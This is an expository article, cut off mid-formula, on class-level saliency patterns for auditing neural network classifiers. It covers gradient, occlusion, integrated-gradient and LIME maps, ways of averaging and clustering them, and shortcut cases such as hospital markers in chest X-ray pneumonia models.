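# Class-level saliency patterns as explanations of neural network decisions

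## What a class-level pattern is

A class-level saliency pattern, or class-level pattern, is an input pattern or small set of patterns that represents what a trained neural network uses as evidence for one output class. Researchers derive it from many example inputs, whereas an ordinary saliency map covers a single input and scores each part by how much it mattered to the network's output. Class-level patterns are mainly useful to auditors who already know a network's test accuracy and want to know what it relies on, because a network can classify test data correctly using features that don't predict the class in other data.

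### Class scores and saliency maps

A classifier takes an input, such as an image $I$, and produces one number per class: the class score, $S_c(I)$ for class $c$. A neural network computes these scores through layers of simple units, whose weights training has adjusted on labelled examples. Scores can take any value, so most classifiers convert them into probabilities. Where the classes exclude one another, the usual conversion is the softmax function:

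$$P_c(I) = \frac{\exp S_c(I)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(I)}$$

The probability of a class can therefore rise just because the scores of other classes fall, so an explanation of the score may differ from an explanation of the probability. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an elephant photograph whose three top classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps of what supported each score looked alike, since the three kinds share most of their features, but the maps for the probabilities differed because the ears distinguished one kind from another. Medical networks that report several findings at once usually avoid this coupling by converting each score to a probability separately, so that pneumonia and fluid around the lung can both be rated likely.

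A gradient map is a saliency map computed from derivatives of a class score, with respect to the input or to an internal layer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, in which the size of each weight tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score at $I_0$. For a grey-scale image the map is then

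$$M_{ij} = \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}(I_0) \right|$$

and for a colour image they took the largest value over the colour channels. A pixel gets a high value if a small change to it would move the class score a lot. That is a statement about slope. As Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, point out, such a map indicates which pixels would make a handwritten digit belong more or less to its class, which is a different matter from what makes it belong there now.

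A perturbation map comes from hiding or changing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and noted the probability of the correct class at every position. If $I_0^{(r)}$ is the image with region $r$ covered, one can write the resulting occlusion map as

$$O_r = P_c(I_0) - P_c(I_0^{(r)})$$

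A positive value means that the region supported the class, and a negative value means that the region counted against the class. One picture showed a Pomeranian with a ball. When the dog's face was covered, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

Four other tools are in wide use, and all of them explain one input at a time. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed, is a gradient map taken at the last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps track of position but already responds to things like object parts. Each feature map $A^k$ in that layer is a grid recording where one learned feature appears. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero, which leaves a coarse heatmap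 (14 by 14 cells in the networks they used) to stretch over the image. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accumulates derivatives along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The values for all pixels add up to the difference in the output $F$ between input and baseline. Accumulating gradients from the baseline to the input helps because a plain gradient can miss a feature that matters. For example, a function might rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stay flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ its derivative is zero, although $x$ alone raised the output.

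Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's output back through the layers towards the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes a basic rule in which each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. Pixels end up with positive relevance (evidence for the class) or negative relevance (evidence against it). LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is a perturbation method. It greys out random combinations of image patches, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to variants close to the original image. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. LIME needs only the classifier's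 outputs, so it works on any classifier.

These tools are still in use. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applies seven of them, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion, to a chest X-ray network with 14 classes, and concludes that the network's predictions rest on anatomically relevant areas rather than quirks of the dataset. That conclusion is about the network as a whole, but the maps are of confirmed positive images, so they support it less strongly than it may seem.

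### One decision or a whole class

Suppose a hospital is considering a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and someone suspects that the network is relying on a marker that one hospital puts on its images. The suspicion has a basis in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. Because these rates differed so much, ranking images by hospital alone gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.861, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. A second network, trained to name the hospital, recognised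 99.95% of the NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to tell left from right.

Networks trained to detect pneumonia seem to use the hospital an image came from, although the evidence above doesn't prove that this one used the token. Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai images and 0.1% of the NIH images showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.899 on images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. When the rates were equal, the AUCs were 0.739 and 0.732.

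A doctor with one patient wants to know why the network labelled this X-ray "pneumonia". A saliency map suits that purpose, and if it highlights the token, the doctor has good reason to distrust the prediction. The auditor has to approve or reject the network for thousands of future patients, and so needs to know what it uses as evidence for pneumonia in general. One map is not enough to show this. The token may have mattered in this image only because the lungs were hard to read, and even if a map highlights only the lungs, the token may still change the prediction for the next patient. The auditor could look through a few hundred maps, but would then be combining them by eye, with no record of how.

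For the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals, heatmaps of individual images gave a different answer from an average over many images. The individual heatmaps, normalised to highlight only the most influential spots, pointed at the token. The researchers also averaged the evidence over 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions. The corners stood out here too, but in a typical image about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. An auditor who had seen only the individual maps might have cropped out the token and considered the problem solved. The average suggests that cropping would have left most of the evidence in place, though it does not show what in those regions identifies the hospital.

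Other researchers make the same distinction in different terms. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model. They warn that an explanation can be faithful near one input without being faithful to the model overall, because features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. Montavon and colleagues use "interpreting" for a class and "explaining" for a decision. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls explanations of single samples "local", explanations of what a class of samples shares "semi-local", and explanations of the model's whole decision logic, regardless of class, "global". Class-level patterns are semi-local in this scheme.

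### Where the idea comes from

Both kinds of answer appear side by side in the 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues. Besides the gradient map, they computed a synthetic image for each class, by looking for an image that scores as high as possible without extreme pixel values:

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The optimisation starts from a blank image and changes its pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. The second term penalises large pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Simonyan and colleagues stated explicitly that the resulting image depicts the network's notion of a class, whereas a saliency map is specific to one image. Erhan and colleagues had used this kind of optimisation in 2009 on units inside a network.

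Montavon and colleagues describe synthetic images as mostly grey, with a few edges and colour patterns at strategic places, and note that they can look unnatural even when they produce a strong class response. An auditor would find it hard to tell from such an image what the network would do with a real X-ray. A class may also come in several distinct forms that no single image represents, so the definition of a class-level pattern allows for a small set of images.

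Later researchers sought the same kind of answer using real example inputs. One approach is to compute saliency maps for many examples and combine them, for instance by averaging or clustering. Because a pixel in one image has no direct counterpart in the next, *MorphoSHAP* (2026) adds up the evidence by the shape and size of image structures. Another approach is to search for an input pattern that makes the network predict the class. In *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021) look for a small set of pixels that produces the target class when pasted onto images of other classes. They wanted to show what a network had learned about an entire class, because existing maps covered only individual samples.

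In an audit that uses either method, the auditor first writes down what the network ought to rely on, then derives the pattern and checks that it reflects the network and is not an artefact of the method. Comparing the pattern with the written list is worthwhile only after this check. A mismatch may point to a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not the evidence the task is about. For questions about particular cases, the auditor goes back to single-input maps.

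### Expected evidence

The written list is the expected evidence, meaning the input features that should decide the class according to domain knowledge. For pneumonia, it would name changes inside the lungs and describe what they look like. It would not include the token or the image borders. A chest tube is a harder case, because it is a treatment for a collapsed lung and, as Zech and colleagues note, appears in many of the NIH images labelled with that condition. A network that detects tubes could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need to be found. The tube is therefore not expected evidence, however well it predicts the label. In other tasks, context may be legitimate evidence, and the auditor has to decide whether it is.

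The auditor must fix all this before seeing the pattern, because people are good at finding reasons for what they see. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, list specific, falsifiable hypotheses first among their recommendations. They warn that inspecting visualisations invites experimenter bias and gives researchers extra freedom to choose an analysis after the fact. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which includes a survey of how researchers use saliency maps for game-playing networks, cites a published explanation that the network noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. It is unclear what experiment could show this explanation to be false.

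*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of saliency maps for text, calls this bias "explanation confirmation bias". The researchers admit that before the study they had shown it themselves, rating machine-made maps as good when the maps highlighted the words they would have picked and feeling disappointed when they did not. Plausibility is weak evidence in any case, since common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses the problem at length).

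Two studies of networks that detect COVID-19 in X-rays show how much the interpretation of a saliency map depends on the list. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) report saliency maps that highlighted the outline of the heart. They took this as a warning sign, because radiologists do not routinely look there for COVID-19 and because the data sources differed in how patients were positioned. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* also reports highlighting along the margins of the heart, but counts them among the clinically relevant regions. The data differ, and both readings may be right about their own networks. But an auditor with only the map, and no list made in advance, could have argued for either reading.

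It is also easier to list the features that should count towards a decision than those that should not. At Mount Sinai, portable X-rays from the emergency department carried distinctive text and were stored with inverted colours. A network could distinguish them from inpatient images without error, and the two groups of patients had different rates of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues noticed the text only when they went through the images by hand.

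## Combining the saliency maps of many examples

Once the auditor has written down the expected evidence, they need a pattern to compare it with. The most direct way to get one is to combine the saliency maps of many examples. For class $c$ and examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the simplest combination is an average:

$$\bar{M}_c = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} T_k\big(N(M_c(x_k))\big)$$

$M_c(x_k)$ is the saliency map of one example. $N$ puts the maps on a common scale, and $T_k$ moves each map into a common coordinate frame, so that a given position means the same thing in every map. If no such frame exists, the auditor can sort the maps into groups and keep one pattern per group. Each part of the formula involves a choice, and different choices can give different patterns for the same network.

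### Choosing the examples

The auditor can select examples by their true label or their predicted label. The predicted label usually fits better, because a class-level pattern should represent what the network uses as evidence. For the pneumonia network, selecting by true label includes X-rays of pneumonia that the network missed and leaves out healthy patients whom it wrongly labelled "pneumonia". Those false alarms are valuable in an audit because the expected evidence is absent, so something else must have led to the prediction. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2020) and *Class Introspection* (Kage and Andreadis, 2021) both group examples by predicted label.

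One can also keep only the examples that the network classified correctly. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) offers this option for a map that accumulates during training, so that the network's early mistakes do not distort it. The pattern becomes cleaner but no longer reflects false alarms. An auditor with enough examples can average the maps for correct predictions and false alarms separately and compare the two.

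Another question is how much weight to give to examples that the network was unsure about. Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. These networks use each node's own features (for a paper, the words it contains) together with those of its neighbours. In one variant of GRAFT, each example counts in proportion to the probability $p_c$ that the network assigns to the class:

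$$\frac{\sum_k p_c(x_k)\,|M_c(x_k)|}{\sum_k p_c(x_k)}$$

To score a pattern, Sahoo and Mishra measured how well the network classified when given only the pattern's top 20 features. By their published figures, weighting by confidence raised this score by more than 0.005 on seven of 13 datasets (they count nine), and never by more than 0.05. It made no difference on two graphs where the network was right less than 35% of the time. The gain is small, and the weighting may make a shortcut harder to detect if it decides only borderline cases, because those get the least weight.

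GRAFT also selects examples for variety. It takes ten nodes per class, starting with the node nearest to the class average in the network's last hidden layer. It then keeps adding the node that lies farthest from all those it already has:

$$e_{j+1} = \arg\max_{v} \min_{i \le j} \lVert h_v - h_{e_i} \rVert_2$$

where $h_v$ is the hidden-layer representation of node $v$. This picks up unusual members of the class that a few typical examples would miss. It also gives them more influence than their numbers warrant, since all ten exemplars count equally, however many nodes resemble each one. Sahoo and Mishra do prove a limit on how far the result can stray from an average over the whole class, but the proof assumes that every exemplar stands for about the same number of nodes.

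GRAFT's selection was compared with ten nodes drawn at random on three datasets. The top-20 feature lists from repeated random draws had an average overlap (features in both lists divided by features in either) of only 0.19, 0.12 and 0.43. GRAFT's selection gives an overlap of 1 only because it picks the same nodes every time. The random draws scored slightly higher on the accuracy test (0.776 against 0.756 on Cora, a set of 2,708 linked papers). Ten examples therefore seem too few to settle which features belong in a top 20.

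The choice of saliency method also affects the results. When Sahoo and Mishra replaced integrated gradients with the simpler gradient-times-input method, the score of one type of network on Cora fell from 0.718 to 0.405, though the two methods often tied on another dataset. Kage and Andreadis found LIME's patches too coarse for comparing examples and switched to SHAP, which estimates each pixel's average contribution to the output over many combinations of the other pixels.

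### Signs and scales

Suppose that a feature scores +0.6 in half of the examples and −0.6 in the other half. The signed mean is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.6) = 0$$

which is also what a feature gets if the network ignores it. The mean of the absolute values is 0.6, which is also what a feature gets if it supports the class strongly every time. A signed mean measures whether the feature counts for or against the class on balance, and an absolute mean measures how much it matters in either direction. It costs nothing to report both, and a large gap between them means that the feature's role changes from one example to the next.

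Some researchers set negative values to zero before averaging, which would give 0.3 here. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) does this within single images and then scales the rest to sum to one, on the grounds that negative attributions are generally unreliable. This worked better than several schemes that kept the negative values, but the aim was to predict where people look. An auditor who drops negative values cannot see what counts against a class.

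The order of averaging and taking the absolute value also matters. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the saliency over each named segment of an image and then takes the absolute value, so positive and negative values within a segment cancel. They would add up if the absolute value were taken first.

The median and the maximum are alternatives to the mean. Replacing the mean with the median lowered the score of GRAFT's pattern on Cora from 0.793 to 0.338. Most words are missing from most papers, so the median of a word's attribution is often close to zero even if the word matters a lot when it occurs. The maximum scored higher than the median, at 0.741, but a single odd example can determine it. On a much smaller graph of 251 web pages, the median scored slightly higher than the mean, at 0.314 against 0.286.

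Scaling can change the ranking of features. The values below are invented, for two X-rays and two possible sources of evidence.

| | Metal token | Lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Map of X-ray A | 8 | 2 |
| Map of X-ray B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mean of the unscaled maps | 4.05 | 1.45 |
| Mean after scaling each map to sum to 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Dividing both maps by one constant for the whole dataset would leave the token in first place. Scaling within each image gives every X-ray equal weight, which puts the lungs first. This protects the pattern from extreme values. Kage and Andreadis report that SHAP occasionally gave a pixel a value several orders of magnitude above that of any other pixel in any image. However, with this scaling, an image in which the network found hardly any evidence counts as much as one in which it found plenty.

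With integrated gradients, scaling within each image also discards information held in the size of the values. The signed values in each map sum to the difference in class score from the baseline, so an unscaled signed average sums to the average difference. Taking absolute values also removes this property. Sahoo and Mishra claim it for GRAFT's averages of absolute values, but it holds there only if no attribution is negative. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* uses a cruder solution, ranking the segments within each image. Ranks need little scaling, but they don't show how far ahead the top segment was.

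NormLIME, the method of Ahern and colleagues, mixes both kinds of scale. It starts from LIME's local linear models, in which most features have a weight of zero. The importance of feature $i$ for class $y$ is

$$S_y(i) = \frac{1}{|E_y(i)|} \sum_{w \in E_y(i)} \frac{|w_i|}{\lVert w \rVert_1}\,|w_i|$$

$E_y(i)$ is the set of local models that LIME fitted around inputs the network assigns to class $y$ and that give feature $i$ a nonzero weight. The fraction is the feature's share of all the weight in one local model, and the formula multiplies this share by the feature's weight. For the two X-rays in the table, it gives the token $(0.8 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 0.1)/2 = 3.205$ and the lungs $(0.2 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0.9)/2 = 0.605$. The map with the larger weights still dominates, so NormLIME does not weight the examples equally, despite its name.

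NormLIME divides by the number of local models that use a feature, not by the number of examples. A feature with a large weight in one local model out of a hundred can therefore outrank a feature with a moderate weight in all of them. LIME's own aggregate, as Ahern and colleagues write it, is the square root of the sum of squared weights, which grows with the number of models that use the feature. With NormLIME, that number is worth reporting next to the score.

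Ahern and colleagues tested NormLIME with a user study and with retraining. For the user study, they trained a small network to 99.04% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They made patterns for each digit with four methods: NormLIME, LIME's own aggregate, and two gradient methods, SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which reduce noise by computing gradients for many noisy copies of an image. Online workers with graduate degrees chose the pattern that best highlighted the pixels distinguishing a digit from the other nine. In the 83 surveys that passed the attention checks, NormLIME got 939 votes, LIME 438, VarGrad 151 and SmoothGrad 132.

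The workers' preference is clear, but it concerns how the patterns look, because they knew what a 9 looks like and had no way of knowing what the network used. The comparison also put the gradient methods at a disadvantage, since their patterns were averages over only ten images per digit.

In the retraining test, Ahern and colleagues removed the features that each method ranked lowest, trained the network again and measured the loss in accuracy. Removing half of the pixels caused no loss with either NormLIME's or SHAP's ranking. Beyond 60%, SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME. NormLIME had a clearer lead when they removed features from an inner layer of the network. At 80% removal, the network lost no accuracy with NormLIME and 0.3 percentage points with LIME. At 90%, it lost 0.45 points with NormLIME, 0.6 with LIME and at least 1.25 with every other method. These results are good evidence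 that NormLIME picks out features that matter to the task. As Ahern and colleagues acknowledge, they are weaker evidence of what the original network relied on, because each test trains a new network.

### A shared coordinate frame

Averaging saliency maps position by position assumes that each position refers to the same thing in every map. Suppose each input is a short signal, and its saliency map has a peak of height 1 at position 4 in half of the signals and at position 7 in the rest. The mean then has two peaks of height 0.5, a pattern found in none of the individual maps. Someone who saw only the mean might conclude that the network relies on two weak events in each signal, when it relies on one strong one. If the peaks mark the same event happening earlier or later, shifting the maps to align the events gives a mean with a single peak of height 1. But if the timing distinguishes two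 forms of the class, the shift removes that distinction from the mean.

Some kinds of data have a shared coordinate frame or can easily get one. Software can warp brain scans onto a standard brain, so that a coordinate refers to the same anatomical site in every patient, and it can cut heart recordings into single beats and align them. Researchers have scored averaged saliency maps for both kinds of data against medical knowledge. Photographs have no such frame, so the same pixel may show a bird's beak in one picture and sky in the next.

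Katakam measured how much this matters. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is a matrix that theorists use to study how networks learn features. Its diagonal is the average squared gradient at each pixel $j$:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( \frac{\partial S_{\hat{y}_k}}{\partial x_j}(x_k) \right)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the class that the network predicts for example $x_k$. Squaring prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling. Katakam used this diagonal as one saliency map for the whole dataset and compared it with integrated gradients, which gave a separate map for every image. The test images were 8 by 8 pixels and contained a four-pixel shape, a T or an L, that determined the class. The score is the area that lies in both the shape and the highlighted region, divided by the area that lies in either.

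| How the shape appears | Average squared gradient | Integrated gradients | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position, added to the background | 0.235 | 0.218 | 0.059 |
| Fixed position, multiplied with the background | 0.337 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Random position and rotation | 0.080 | 0.540 | 0.061 |

Averaging saliency maps can even help when the shape is always in the same position. When the shape multiplies a noisy background, the gradient at the shape's pixels depends on the noise in that particular image, and integrated gradients did worse than chance. Over thousands of images, this noise averages out. When the shape's position varies between images, the average map spreads over the whole picture and is hardly better than a random map, although the network still detects the shape and integrated gradients can show where it was.

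Squaring did not help in a fourth version of the task, where no method scored above 0.01. In this version, the effect of each pixel on the class reversed depending on the values of the other pixels, as with the feature that scored +0.6 and −0.6.

The results were less convincing on realistic pictures. On computer-generated scenes in which a network had to decide whether metal or rubber objects dominated, the average squared gradient scored 0.149 and integrated gradients 0.109. Katakam counts this as a 37% improvement, but a random map scored 0.130, and the brightest pixel of the averaged map never fell on a relevant object. The method also pools all the classes. A class-level pattern would require averaging only over the examples predicted as one class, which Katakam leaves to future work.

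Chest X-rays are not aligned as closely as brain scans that have been warped onto a template, but they are better aligned than photographs, because the heart and lungs are in roughly the same place in most of them. *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2023) uses this alignment in a classifier called Attri-Net, which computes an average map for each class during training. For a finding such as an enlarged heart, one part of Attri-Net produces a map $M_c(x)$ of the changes that would make the X-ray $x$ look like one without the finding. A second network, trained to tell the altered X-rays from real ones, keeps these changes realistic. A linear classifier then uses only a coarse version of the map to decide whether the finding is present.

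During training, Attri-Net also learns two images for each finding, the class centres $v_1$ and $v_0$. They minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_c=0} \lVert M_c(x) - v_0 \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_c=1} \lVert M_c(x) - v_1 \rVert_2^2$$

where $y_c$ is the true label. The image with the smallest average squared distance to a set of maps is their mean. So $v_1$ approximates the average map of X-rays with the finding, and $v_0$ that of X-rays without it. The same term also pulls the individual maps towards the centres, which could make them look more alike than they otherwise would. In practice the effect seems to be small. When the group added this term in a longer study, *Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024), the AUC on one dataset went from 0.778 to 0.779.

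The longer study also tested whether a class centre can reveal a shortcut. Sun and colleagues stamped the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. In the class centre for that finding, the text was plainly legible, and 74.7% of its pixels were among the most important tenth of all pixels. The text also appeared faintly in the centre for fluid in the lungs, although nobody had linked it to that label. They suggest this is because the two conditions often occur together. When they retrained the network with a penalty for maps that highlighted anything outside the central part of the image, the share of the text's pixels in the most important tenth fell to 0.2%.

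Text in a fixed place is the easiest shortcut to detect by averaging. If the text had been in a different place in each image, the class centre would have blurred it, just as the moving shapes disappeared from Katakam's map. The success of the penalty is also less certain than the figure suggests, because the part of Attri-Net that draws the maps still receives the whole X-ray and could in principle respond to the text by changing pixels near the heart. Attri-Net is also itself a classifier, and its class centres explain only its own decisions, so they cannot help an auditor judge an existing network. Its AUC on the X-rays on which this test was based was close to that of a standard network (0.873 against 0.875).

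In some data, the encoding of the inputs already gives all examples a common frame. In the citation graphs that Sahoo and Mishra used, each feature stands for the same word in every paper, so GRAFT can average across papers without aligning them. They tested it by planting a feature that was present in 95% of the nodes of one class and 5% of all other nodes. After retraining, the feature ranked first for that class in nine of 11 combinations of dataset and network type, and second or third in the other two. They point out that counting which features are common in the class would also have found it. However, a count cannot show whether the network uses the feature.

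In every case, the planted feature also appeared in the top 20 of at least one other class, and in four cases it appeared in those of all the other classes. Sahoo and Mishra attribute this to the network relying on the feature for other classes too. Taking absolute values may be part of the reason, because a feature that counts strongly against a class ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly for it.

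The overlap between GRAFT's lists ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across networks of the same type trained from different random starting points and data splits. The overlap of 1.00 came from networks that scored 0.2 with their top 20 features, which is chance level for five classes. A shared frame makes an average meaningful for one network, but it doesn't establish that the pattern is a property of the task.

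### Several patterns for one class

For photographs, researchers find the regions of each image that matter to the network's decision, group them by what they depict instead of where they are, and keep one pattern per group. The hard part is deciding whether two regions in different images depict the same thing.

Godi, Carletti and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Architectures by Visual Summaries*, combine the maps by matching the images themselves. For each image, they search for the smallest mask that destroys the class score when the region it covers is blurred. They add a penalty, $\sum_u |1 - m(u)|\,m(u)$, which is zero only when every mask value $m(u)$ is 0 or 1, so the mask consists of separate regions with sharp edges. A matching algorithm then compares candidate object parts across all images of the class by appearance and layout, and a clustering algorithm groups the parts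 that overlap with the masks and determines the number of groups automatically. Each group is a "visual summary" and contains about 32 images on average.

They did this for 18 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and asked 50 people to name what each summary showed. For "robin", the most common names were head, body, legs, wings and tail. People agreed almost perfectly on "oboe" and "jeans" but much less on "saxophone". For "cowboy hat", the names were ear, face and chin. None of these is part of a hat, so an auditor would want to know whether the network recognises the hat or the person wearing it.

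Godi and colleagues also found more summaries for more accurate networks. The average per class rose from 5 for AlexNet, which classified 57.1% of ImageNet images correctly, to 6.33 for ResNet-50, which classified 76.2% correctly. They conclude that better networks recognise more distinct parts, but they compared only four networks, so the evidence is only suggestive. The matching also sometimes paired the wrong parts when cars faced in opposite directions or animals were in very different poses.

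Another approach is to use the network's own neurons to define similarity. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) worked with a network that distinguishes 200 bird species. They used a variant of LRP that follows relevance through one neuron at a time, producing about 8,000 maps per image. They kept the maps of the 300 neurons that mattered most for the species and compressed them into ten with non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds many maps as sums of a few basic ones.

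These ten maps still depend on where the bird is and which way it faces, so one cannot compare them across images pixel by pixel. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore describe each map by its similarity to each of the 300 neuron maps of the same image, which gives a list of 300 numbers that contains no positions. If certain neurons respond to a white wing stripe, a map of the stripe will resemble those neurons' maps whether the bird faces left or right. The researchers then cluster the lists for all images of a species, and each cluster becomes one pattern. Most species had between four and ten patterns.

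An annotator marked the features that a bird guide recommends for identifying five similar-looking species, in 60 images of each, so that the clusters could be compared with them. For each species, one or two clusters matched a marked feature well, such as the yellow belly of the cedar waxwing. In other cases the network's features differed from the guide's. The network treated two white wing stripes as separate features, although the guide counts them as one, and it combined an orange beak with a striped crown, which the guide lists separately.

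Some of the remaining clusters had no clear meaning, but others matched unmarked descriptions elsewhere in the guide. These matches are weaker evidence because the researchers looked for them after seeing the clusters. One of these clusters highlighted thin branches around cedar waxwings, and the guide mentions that the birds perch on the tips of thin branches to reach fruit. Kondapaneni and colleagues treat this as a sensible feature, but an auditor who had listed only the bird as expected evidence would call it a shortcut.

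*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) uses the names of object parts as a common frame for comparing images. People label the parts in a small share of the images, and an algorithm transfers the labels to similar-looking images by comparing the network's internal features. Across 158 categories, 84.28% of the transferred labels were correct. For each image, a search then finds small sets of patches that keep the class score at 90% or more of its original value when everything else is blurred. Every patch in a set must be needed to meet that threshold. An image often has several such sets, and each becomes a list of part names, such as head, wing and beak.

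To summarise a class, Rathore and Tadepalli pick the list that covers the most images, remove those images, and repeat until none remain. This produces a series of rules, each with the share of new images it accounts for. People can read these rules more easily than a heatmap, but the rules depend on the part labels, about one in six of which is wrong. A rule may also hold for other classes, since a head and a wing can be enough for many kinds of bird.

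In a version of the method with rules such as "head above body", Rathore and Tadepalli removed all rules that involved the background because they considered those rules uninformative. The remaining rules covered a smaller share of the images, so the network could evidently reach some of its decisions with the help of the background. An auditor looking for shortcuts would want to see the removed rules.

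### When one pattern is too few

Most of these methods assume that the user already knows whether a class needs one pattern or several. A simple check is to compute the standard deviation of each feature's scores along with their mean. The feature that scored +0.6 and −0.6 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. In the example with the shifted peaks, both positions have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If all maps showed the same pattern, the standard deviations would be close to zero. Comparing the average with the individual maps also helps. If the average resembles none of them, it is not a pattern that the network responds to.

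The spread shows that the maps differ but not how many kinds of map there are. Kage and Andreadis look for hidden subclasses by clustering the maps within each predicted class. They tested this on MNIST by giving two digits, such as 1 and 8, the same label and training a network on the altered labels. They computed SHAP maps for the test images, reduced each map from 784 values to five, and clustered the results with an algorithm that does not require the number of clusters in advance. The merged class split into two large clusters, while each of the other classes formed one. Clustering the images themselves failed to separate 1 from 8, although it did separate 0 from 1. This suggests that the maps contain information about the network's decisions that is hard to get from the raw pixels.

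Kage and Andreadis acknowledge that their test was easy. A 1 and an 8 differ far more than most subclasses an auditor would meet, and MNIST digits are centred and similar in size. Their way of reducing the maps is sensitive to shifts and rotations, so with ordinary photographs of birds, two clusters might reflect only which way the birds face. The number of clusters also depends on how close two maps must be to count as neighbours. With a poor setting, the algorithm puts the whole class into one cluster or labels most of it as noise. An auditor should try several settings and trust a split only if it persists across them.

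Rules like those of Rathore and Tadepalli show more directly whether one pattern is enough, because each rule is reported with the share of new images it covers. If the first rule covers 90% of them, one pattern may be enough, but if it covers a third, the auditor needs the other patterns too.

When there are several groups, the next step is to look at the inputs in each, because the maps alone are not enough to tell what the groups represent. They may be different forms of a disease, different viewing angles or different hospitals. Researchers use clustering to expose shortcuts because of this last possibility. A single group does not prove that the class is uniform. If a network learns to recognise all the other classes and assigns whatever is left to this one, its maps may contain no trace of the subclasses.

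## Searching for an input pattern that makes the network predict the class

Averages and clusters summarise how a network treated many individual images. One can also find a class-level pattern by trying candidate patterns on the network and keeping whatever makes it predict the class. This search doesn't need a shared coordinate frame, because it doesn't compare positions across saliency maps. But the result depends on the material the search may use and on how one measures success, and an auditor can make mistakes in both choices.

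### Choosing pixels from a canvas

The search that Zhao and colleagues propose involves a target class $y$ and two kinds of image. One image, the canvas $x_c$, supplies the pixels of the pattern. The other images, $x_n$, come from classes other than $y$ and serve as backgrounds. A mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1 controls the mix:

$$\tilde{x} = m * x_c + (1 - m) * x_n$$

The multiplication is pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the mix shows the canvas, and where it is 0, the mix shows the background. The canvas and the mask stay the same while the backgrounds change, so the mask has to select pixels that work on many different images. To find it, the search minimises

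$$L(m) = -\log f_y(\tilde{x}) + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert m \rVert_1}{n}$$

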